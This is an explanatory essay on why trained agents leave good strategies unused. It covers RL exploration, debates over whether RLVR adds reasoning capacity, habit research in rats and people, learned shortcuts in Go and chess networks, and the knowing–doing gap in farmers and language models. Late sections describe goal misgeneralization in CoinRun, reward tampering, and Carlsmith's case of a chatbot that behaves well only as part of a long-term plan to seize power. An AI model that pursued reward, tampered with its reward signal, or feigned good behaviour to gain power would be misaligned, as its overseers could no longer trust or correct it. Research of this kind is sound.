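Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that scored well more likely. A behavior that the system never produces gets no score, however good it would have been. If a behavior has probability p in each episode of training, the chance that it turns up at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

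If an agent has a one in a million chance of trying a strategy in each episode, the chance that it tries the strategy at least once is about 10% over 100,000 episodes and more than 99.99% over 10 million. A strategy that takes several steps can easily be this rare. For example, if a strategy takes six independent steps and the agent has a one in ten chance of taking each, it will complete all six in about one episode in a million.

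The formula assumes that p stays fixed, but training changes it. As the system gets better at another behavior that earns reward, it may produce the rare behavior even less often, just as the agent in the earlier example stops choosing B. Practice on related behavior can instead make the rare behavior more likely. Enough training can also produce very unlikely behavior, as when agents playing hide-and-seek discovered new tactics over many millions of games.

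Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out what happens in a common method for training language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The size and direction of the update depend on each attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

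If one attempt in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the model shifts toward the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, where a new strategy would help the most.

Language models, however, have already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so their initial behavior isn't random. The chance that they try a strategy people have described in writing may be far higher than one in a million.

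### Does reinforcement learning find new strategies?

This has led to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which takes a base model that has mostly learned to predict text and trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The dispute is over whether this training can find strategies that the base model lacked, or only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

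In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training lets models solve problems that were previously out of reach. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the model becomes much more useful, but the problem was already within its reach.

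The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Training had made the models more likely to use strategies they already had, so it changed their propensities more than their capabilities.

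A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a later experiment on 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

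Training can even remove strategies that a model already has. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach to such a problem, and if that approach is wrong, the model stops producing the rarer correct solution.

Other research has found that training can expand the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study of prolonged training, ProRL (2025), which reported this effect when reinforcement learning was longer and carefully controlled. The experiment with the 29 problems also gives some support. Its researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, a gain they attribute to better reasoning rather than better formatting.

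In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do before training starts. Qu taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. The models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

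Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the three models. The third, Gemma, raised its first-attempt success rate from 0% to 48%. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes gave the training something to reinforce. Showing the other two models just 100 worked combinations had a similar effect, and they then improved by 27 and 39 percentage points. So a model can have every skill a strategy requires and still never learn the strategy, because it never happens to combine those skills.

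Two other experiments suggest that a model can learn a method without first succeeding completely, or when complete successes are rare. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on puzzles in which the player combines numbers to hit a target, but left out every puzzle that called for a certain pattern of arithmetic. The base model very rarely applied this pattern where it was needed, even with 512 times as many attempts as were used in training. The trained model learned to apply it, apparently by combining simpler patterns it had practiced. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models mastered some kinds of task that the base model had never solved in testing. The training rewarded partial progress at first and only later required a fully correct answer, so the models had something to learn from before their first complete success.

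A little outside help can serve the same purpose. Cai and colleagues picked ten problems that a model typically needed a little over 32 attempts to solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They showed it a teacher's solutions to these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this in three rounds. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied the new ideas, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning can discover them alone.

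Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the model ever earns a reward for something close to the new strategy. Yue and colleagues mostly studied training that rewards only a correct final answer, and left open whether much more of this training would change the result. Neither side's experiments establish an upper limit for today's leading systems, because they used far smaller models and mostly short problems.

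### How well language-model agents explore

A language model can also explore after training, by trying things out during a task. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks with tempting traps. In one, the agent looks for the largest reward in a branching tree, but can check only a limited number of points. Some branches offer good rewards early on and then barely improve, while others start badly and end much higher.

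The models tended to commit to a branch and follow it to the end. GPT-5 scored 62% as much as a search program a few lines long when both had 36 checks, and 79% as much when both had 60. The researchers told the models to find the highest reward, so they were not pursuing some other aim. The program did well with the same number of checks, so the budget was large enough. Dividing the budget among separate runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores, although the researchers prove that this can't beat a single run that searches optimally.

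GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones have improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come with no rules or stated goal. An agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

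Some of the early failures were due to memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. An agent that forgets what it has tried is much like a farmer who never noted the size of his pods. Periodic summaries also helped the models in JafariRaviz and colleagues' experiments.

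Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. Scores on the public games rose to between 95% and 99% without retraining, although the researchers reran the games that went badly with a second model or setting and kept the better score. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a special setup. The low scores earlier in the year are therefore weak evidence of what the models could discover with a good way to record and test what they had seen.

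## Habits and learned heuristics

An agent can remember what it has seen accurately and still not use that memory when it acts. Someone who has driven the same way to work for ten years does not compare routes every morning, so a faster new road may go unused for months. In Luchins's jar puzzles, it was unclear whether people failed to think of the short solution or used the long one automatically. Psychologists have a test for automatic behavior, but it has given much clearer results with rats than with people.

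### How to test for a habit

People often repeat an action because it keeps getting them what they want. A habit in the strict sense is a response that continues even when they no longer want the result. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a way to tell these apart, the outcome-devaluation test. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), it runs like this:

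1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

If the rat now presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, it had been pressing in order to get them. If it presses just as much, the familiar surroundings are enough to trigger the pressing. The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage, because a rat that got a nauseating pellet after every press would soon learn to stop, even if its pressing was a habit.

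Rats with moderate training press a lever less for food they no longer want, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Repetition does not always have this effect. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) point out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that rats trained on two actions for two different foods still respond less for a food they no longer want, even after extensive training. The same seems to be true of going to the food tray, the last step before eating, although there is less evidence for this.

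### Stored values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan explain these results with two ways of choosing an action. In model-based control, the agent predicts the outcome of each action and works out what that outcome is worth now. In model-free control, the agent stores one number for each action in each situation and favors the action with the highest number. The number summarizes how rewarding the action has been, but does not record what the reward was.

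*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a standard rule for updating the stored values. Leaving out a term that passes credit back to earlier steps, it is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the next action in the next situation. The term in brackets is how much better the outcome was than the stored value predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much that value changes in response.

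Suppose that α is 0.1, a pellet is worth 1 to a rat, and grooming itself instead is worth 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that the pellet arrives straight after the press and nothing follows it.

- **Training:** after many rewarded presses, the stored value of pressing is close to 1.
- **Devaluation:** the pellet now makes the rat ill and is worth −1, but the rat is away from the lever, so the stored value stays at 1.
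- **Test:** the stored values favor pressing (1 against 0.2), but a planner would groom, because it can foresee a pellet worth −1.

Each unrewarded press in the test multiplies the stored value by 0.9, so the value falls below that of grooming after 16 presses. It would fall at the same rate for a rat that still liked the pellets, which is why experimenters compare the two groups instead of just waiting for the pressing to stop.

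An agent that relies on stored values can also miss improvements. Suppose the rat sees that a chain on the opposite wall now delivers five pellets. A planner can use this information at once, but the stored value of pulling the chain will not change until the rat pulls it. The devaluation test detects this mechanism by changing what the agent wants. The chain example is closer to the usual case of an unexploited strategy, in which the agent wants the same thing as before and a better way to get it has appeared.

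Relying on stored values can still be sensible. Planning takes time and memory, and errors build up with every step. Stored values are quick to use but need more experience to become accurate. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of a few early experiences, so it guides behavior at first. With more training, the brain shifts to stored values, especially for actions several steps away from the reward, where planning is most prone to error. When a rat has to learn about two actions and two foods, it has less experience of each, so it continues to rely on planning.

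Studies of brain lesions support the idea of two systems. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same mixture in 17 people, who each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first picked one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30%. On that screen, they made a second choice that could win money. Suppose a participant picks symbol A, lands on the screen that A rarely leads to, and wins. Model-free learning makes the participant more likely to pick A again. A planner would switch to the other symbol, which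 is more likely to lead back to the winning screen.

The participants' choices showed both patterns. In the best-fitting model, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning. But *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people who received more detailed instructions mostly planned, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. It also showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two, and that many participants did misunderstand it. Some of what looked like habit was probably planning from wrong beliefs, so the 61% is a poor guide to how much of human behavior relies on stored values.

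### Attempts to create habits in people

If human habits formed as they do in rats, more practice should make people less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper in 2018, only one experiment had shown this. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, two of which closely copied the Tricomi experiment.

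| Task | Participants | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
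| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

None of the five experiments showed that more practice produced stronger habits. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants so. Pedal presses to protect that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still at risk. The amount of practice made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least.

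These results do not rule out habits that take longer to form. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Participants in all five experiments also sometimes responded for outcomes they were supposed to no longer want, particularly in the snack experiments.

But those leftover responses may not be habits. Someone who is full of chocolate may go on earning it to eat later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the snacks with money, so that after devaluation one of the two outcomes meant a financial loss. Among 107 students, extra training again had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. If anything, students with more training adjusted better. Of the 52 with three days of training, 40 fell into the group that clearly changed its behavior,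 compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. The students who adjusted least also rated the devalued outcome higher, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions and still wanted it. A reanalysis of two earlier snack experiments found a similar link between habit-like pressing and not having been put off the food.

People show much clearer signs of habit when they have to act fast. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Participants who could take their time learned the new keys in about 40 trials, no more slowly than when they had barely practiced the old ones.

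The researchers then made them respond exactly on the last of four tones, and varied how long before that tone the symbol appeared. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, participants often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds in which an accurate response was possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common than after minimal practice. With more time, participants usually pressed the new key. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the familiar symbol makes people prepare the old response automatically, but that a deliberate choice can replace it before they move. Another 14 people, who practiced for 20 days and 20,000 trials, were even more likely to press the old key when rushed.

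However, pressing a key that is no longer correct is different from pursuing an outcome that is no longer wanted. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days and then tested them differently. For 28 people, the researchers reversed some of the correct responses. These people made the old responses 28 percentage points less often with the longest preparation times than with the shortest, much as in the earlier experiment. The other 29 learned that one outcome now lost them points, so they should stop responding for it. Even with half a second or less to prepare, they held back on about 83% of those trials, and extra time did not reduce their slips. A small effect of time pressure appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to miss responses when rushed.

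Memory also played a part. Participants correctly recalled which signal went with which outcome 93% of the time at the start, but only 79% after training, and those who remembered less tended to distinguish less between the wanted and unwanted outcomes. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to cannot adjust when its outcome loses value, even if they are trying to plan.

Other studies report positive results. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in their daily lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practiced more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants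 in one version and 30% in another, and nobody has yet checked whether the task agrees with other measures of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate stale popcorn in a cinema but not in a meeting room.

So practice leaves people with responses that can slip out when they are rushed. There is much weaker evidence that it makes people who have time to think keep pursuing something they no longer want. Habit therefore explains a momentary error better than it explains why someone passes over a good strategy for years. An important qualification is that in most of these experiments the researchers announced the change, which itself prompts people to think again. Someone who types with two fingers usually gets no such prompt.

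### How learned heuristics differ from habits

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) distinguish habits, which familiar cues trigger directly, from automatic behavior that depends on having a goal. Many learned heuristics depend on goals in this way. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader whose rules of thumb and gut instincts often work better than reasoning explicitly about every trade, but would mislead the trader in another market, such as cryptocurrency.

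This trader would probably pass a devaluation test, because she would stop trading if she stopped caring about profits. But she would trade badly in a market where her rules no longer worked, even if she wanted profits as much as ever. To detect a heuristic, researchers should therefore keep the goal fixed and change the circumstances that made it reliable.

Habits and heuristics also carry over to new situations differently. A habit is tied to particular cues, so changing the setting may be enough to interrupt it, as it was for the popcorn eaters. A heuristic can produce an action the agent has never taken, in a situation it has never seen. By this standard, the recipe Luchins's participants kept using looks more like a heuristic, since the jar sizes changed with each problem and the participants still wanted the right answer.

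Heuristics are also a more useful idea than habits for studying trained neural networks. Researchers can't make winning less rewarding to a chess network, the way feeding an animal makes food less rewarding, but they can test the network in positions where its usual approach fails.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

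The agent's success with the obstacles rules out a general lack of skill, but its goal is less clear. It may have learned to run right as a shortcut to the coin, or to pursue the end of the level for its own sake. In the second case, ignoring the coin was a mistake only by its designers' standards. Training did not distinguish between the two because both earned the reward every time.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one during training.

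The strongest Go programs have a more persistent weakness. They combine a trained network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat them. It exploits their tendency to treat groups of stones that form a closed loop as safe when those groups are in danger. The opponent could beat KataGo, a leading program, even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

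These programs consider the consequences of their moves, and their only aim is to win. But their search relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches. If the network rates a dangerous position as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would reveal the danger. An agent can therefore plan far ahead and still overlook a good move, because a learned shortcut guides which futures it examines and how it rates them.

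In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three repairs: training on hand-made examples of the problem, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same loop. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples without learning what the examples had in common. Wider training was enough in CoinRun, where the coin could vary in only a few ways, but a Go board allows far more variations than these repairs covered.

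### Networks that look ahead

A network can also learn to plan without an outside search program. One of the first detailed cases was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network can choose a strong move without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity on particular squares. Changes on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

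In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. When they altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behavior changed accordingly. The agent also did better when given extra computation before acting, and this ability emerged at about the same point in training as the plans. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the solution at the same time.

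The agent learned to plan even though its training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The training method alone therefore does not show whether a network weighs consequences, and it can be misleading to call a finished agent "model-free" because its training was.

A later study of the Leela network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play, but that its planning depended strongly on the position.

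The network can even find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage after each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, that move ranked first after a middle layer but below another move by the end. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

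When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions, the future moves of the winning line were present in the network's activity and still influenced its output. This is evidence against the explanation that the network's look-ahead had failed and its middle layers had picked the right move by luck. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output scored the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

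About 87% of the puzzles with overlooked moves involved a sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece for a larger gain. In 68%, the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safe features of a position, such as a well-protected king, over aggressive ones. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from these safe features, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

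This is unusually direct evidence of a learned heuristic overriding a better option. The network could find the move, so neither a lack of skill nor a failure to consider it explains the result. A competing aim rewarded in training does not explain it either, because the target the network learns to imitate would put almost all its weight on the winning move in these positions.

The preference for safety may still be worth having. Most sacrifices are bad, and a network pushed toward aggression by an experimenter would presumably play some of the bad ones too. In normal use, Leela combines the network with a separate search, which can catch some of these errors. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often something similar happens in systems that use computers or write, where it is much harder to establish the best action.

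### Does reward become the goal?

The coin experiment raises a broader question about what training makes a system pursue. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who helped develop the mathematical definition of power, argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, and those need not include any thought of reward. Training a system with rewards therefore need not make it want reward, although he thought people often assume it will, much as a person might work for money.

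In the update rule for stored values, the reward r helps to change the values, but once learning stops, the agent chooses by the values alone. Turner also argues that an agent that has never tampered with its reward signal has had no training that reinforces tampering. If the agent could foresee that tampering would change what it cares about, it might have good reason to avoid tampering.

The agent in CoinRun fits this argument, since it received rewards only for coins and ended up running past them. But it is a limited test because the agent had no way to learn that a reward signal existed, whereas a language model can read about how developers train and score systems like itself. Such a model could come to represent reward explicitly and act on it, particularly if doing so improved its scores. Turner's argument shows that this is not automatic, but doesn't rule it out.

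If reward mainly strengthens whatever worked, a trained system might be little more than a collection of shortcuts. It would then leave useful strategies unused whenever no shortcut led to them. The usual reply is that shortcuts stop being enough when tasks become varied enough. Carlsmith points out that people can reason about how to do a task they have never done before, and often do a decent job on the first attempt. He thinks AI systems that match people across many tasks will need a similar "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine". Developers want systems that can deal with new obstacles, and explicit planning is good at that.

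This reply is compatible with Turner's argument, because Turner addresses which goals training produces and Carlsmith addresses how flexibly a system pursues its goals. A system could plan very flexibly toward something other than reward. If Carlsmith is right, varied training should make unexploited strategies rarer whatever the system's goals are.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect some shortcuts to survive. Pressure to act quickly and efficiently in a limited range of situations favors local rules, and every real system has limited resources and experience. He therefore places goal pursuit on a spectrum from brittle to flexible. The most brittle systems stop pursuing their apparent goals when circumstances change a little, while the most flexible find new ways to reach the same goal. He puts people somewhere in the middle, since they can plan a career but also reach into a cookie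 jar without deciding to. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many situations within the game but is brittle in other ways.

The chess and Go results support this view. Both kinds of network trained on huge numbers of positions, yet kept shortcuts that fail in unusual ones. But these are narrow systems, so the results don't show how much more flexible a system would become if it trained on thousands of different kinds of task. A network could also become more flexible in some areas than in others, as Leela's uneven look-ahead suggests.

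Brittleness in some areas would not make a system safe. Carlsmith notes that people are a messy mixture of plans and impulses and still seek power. But he argues that some kinds of power-seeking demand more planning than the training tasks do. A chatbot could earn much of its reward by following good local rules about how to be helpful, but one that behaved well only as part of a long-term plan to gain power would also have to keep track of that plan and be ready to drop its good behavior when the time came. Carlsmith assumes for his report that advanced systems will be capable of this kind of reasoning about means and ends, but he lists confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how the debate about AI alignment might be substantially misguided.

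## Knowing what would work and not doing it

Leela's network sometimes found the winning move and then played a different one. Similarly, people can say what would help them and not do it. The knowing–doing gap is the difference between what an agent can correctly say would work and what it does. An agent shows weak follow-through when it judges that it should use a strategy, all things considered, but doesn't. It shows restraint when it declines a useful strategy because another aim, rule or value counts against it.

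### Telling weak follow-through from restraint

Two hypothetical salespeople, Ana and Ben, both say that phoning former customers would bring in orders, but neither phones anyone. Ana has been meaning to start since spring, while Ben thinks calling people at home is intrusive. Their call records and their answers about what would work are identical.

Ana and Ben would react differently to a change in circumstances. If their manager gives them a list of numbers and a free hour on Monday morning, Ana will probably start calling and Ben will not. If former customers start signing up for calls, Ben loses his reason to hold back, but Ana may keep putting the calls off. The manager would learn less from offering a large bonus, because it could both get Ana moving and outweigh Ben's scruple. Asking them why they haven't called helps only a little, since Ana might cite privacy rather than admit that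 she procrastinates.

Developers want AI systems to act on what they have worked out, so they have good reason to train away weak follow-through. A system that passes up a harmful strategy only because of weak follow-through may start using it after the next round of training. Restraint based on a competing value can survive such training, but only if that value keeps enough weight and the system recognizes when it applies.

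### Farmers who planned to buy fertilizer

Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, looked for weak follow-through among maize farmers in western Kenya. In earlier trials on farmers' own land, they had found that half a teaspoon of fertilizer per plant, applied once the maize was growing, paid well. They estimated that it would add about $10 to $16 a season to an average farmer's maize income of $89, after the cost of the fertilizer and the extra work. Farmers could buy as little as a kilogram at a market about half an hour's walk away. Yet only 29% of the farmers in the sample had used any in the previous two seasons.

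In interviews before the trials, fewer than 2% of farmers called fertilizer unprofitable, while 79% said they did not have enough money for it. Of the farmers who took part in a demonstration program, 97.7% said they planned to use fertilizer the following season, but only 36.4% did. Some may have exaggerated their plans to please their visitors, so the economists based their argument on an experiment instead.

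Their explanation is that farmers have money right after the harvest but do not need fertilizer until months later. A farmer who intends to buy some therefore has little reason to make the trip today rather than next month. But some farmers' patience varies, and when they feel patient they underestimate how often they will be impatient later. By the time the maize needs fertilizer, they have spent the money.

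If this is right, a small push at harvest time should have a large effect. Just after the harvest, an aid organization sent field officers to randomly chosen farmers to sell vouchers for fertilizer at the normal price, with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in cash or maize. The delivery saved them a walk worth perhaps 5% of what the average buyer spent. In the first season, 45% of the farmers who received this offer used fertilizer, compared with 34% of those who didn't receive it.

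| Offer | Farmers who used fertilizer |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Free delivery just after harvest | 38% |
| Free delivery, with the farmer choosing the time of the visit in advance | 47% |
| Free delivery a few months later, when the growing maize needs fertilizer | 33% |
| Free delivery at that later time, at half price | 41% |

These raw figures probably understate the effects, because the group without an offer had used more fertilizer in the past. After adjusting for this, Duflo and colleagues estimate that early free delivery, offered at harvest time, raised use by 16.5 percentage points, about as much as the late half-price offer, which raised it by 14. The late offer of free delivery alone raised it by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant.

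A short calculation shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose that 14% of farmers are always patient, 17% never are, and the other 69% are patient with probability 0.38 at any given time. To buy fertilizer without the program, a farmer in this last group has to be patient twice, once to save the money and again to spend it, but only once with the program.

Without the program: 0.14 + 0.69 × 0.38² = 24%

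With the program: 0.14 + 0.69 × 0.38 = 40%

The economists chose these numbers to fit the observed shares, so the match does not test the theory. The same numbers imply that 60% of farmers would use no fertilizer in three seasons, close to the 57% observed in the comparison group. The predictions were less accurate for farmers who could choose the time of the visit, of whom 47% used fertilizer rather than the predicted 35%.

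Two other results make it less likely that farmers went without fertilizer because they did not know it pays or because they forgot to buy it. When the offers stopped, fertilizer use fell back to the level of the comparison group, but farmers who had just learned that fertilizer pays would presumably have kept buying it. A visit after the harvest to remind farmers to buy early had no significant effect, although that test covered only about 190 people.

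Before the harvest, 44% of the farmers who could choose when the officer visited asked for a visit right after it. A farmer who trusted himself to save would have chosen a later visit and kept his money available until then. Many farmers seem to have known that they might not save, so they were not simply spending on impulse while they had cash.

The most direct evidence comes from earlier pilots that varied when farmers had to pay for fertilizer. When payment was due immediately, 64% of farmers bought it. When they had a few days to pay, 70% ordered but only 30% bought. When they had a few months, 61% ordered and 17% bought. The orders don't seem to have been just politeness, since about as many farmers bought when they had to pay immediately. The pilots took place in different villages and seasons, but a small comparison of 52 farmers in the same season showed the same decline in purchases.

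The experiment did not track what farmers spent the money on. Locals call the months before a harvest the hungry season, and a farmer who spends his fertilizer money on food or medicine may be making the right decision. Poverty is a weaker explanation for buying no fertilizer year after year, because a farmer could start with a kilogram and reinvest the profit. It is also unclear whether to judge the decision by what the farmer prefers in the spring, when he may want to spend the money, or by what he prefers after the harvest, when he would have wanted to prevent it.

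### Models that work out the answer and choose another

Language models can fail to follow through within a single response. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the tests were versions of the slot-machine problem, with 5, 10 or 20 options. In one version, a model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a row of colored buttons with unknown payouts.

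The models were greedy, settling too soon on the best button they had tried. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. When they could not write out their reasoning first, all three tried only about 25% of the buttons.

The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When given a history in which one button appeared repeatedly, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, though it was still greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the models' initial training, in which they learn to imitate text.

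To measure the knowing–doing gap, the researchers told the largest model to use a well-known method called Upper Confidence Bound. The method gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. A standard version of the score is

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent knows little about. After 12 presses, it is about 0.7 for a button pressed ten times and about 1.6 for one pressed twice. A button that the agent has never pressed goes straight to the top.

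The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for these greedy choices.)

Ignorance does not explain the model's choice, because the model had written out the right answer. Restraint is also unlikely, since pressing an untried button doesn't seem to conflict with any value. The model may have lacked the skill to connect a long calculation to its final choice. Or a learned preference for options that had already given rewards may have overridden the calculation, much as a preference for safety did in Leela's network. One result fits the second explanation somewhat better. When the researchers had the model try every button once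 at the start, it did almost as well as the Upper Confidence Bound method. It could use what it had learned about the buttons but was reluctant to try new ones.

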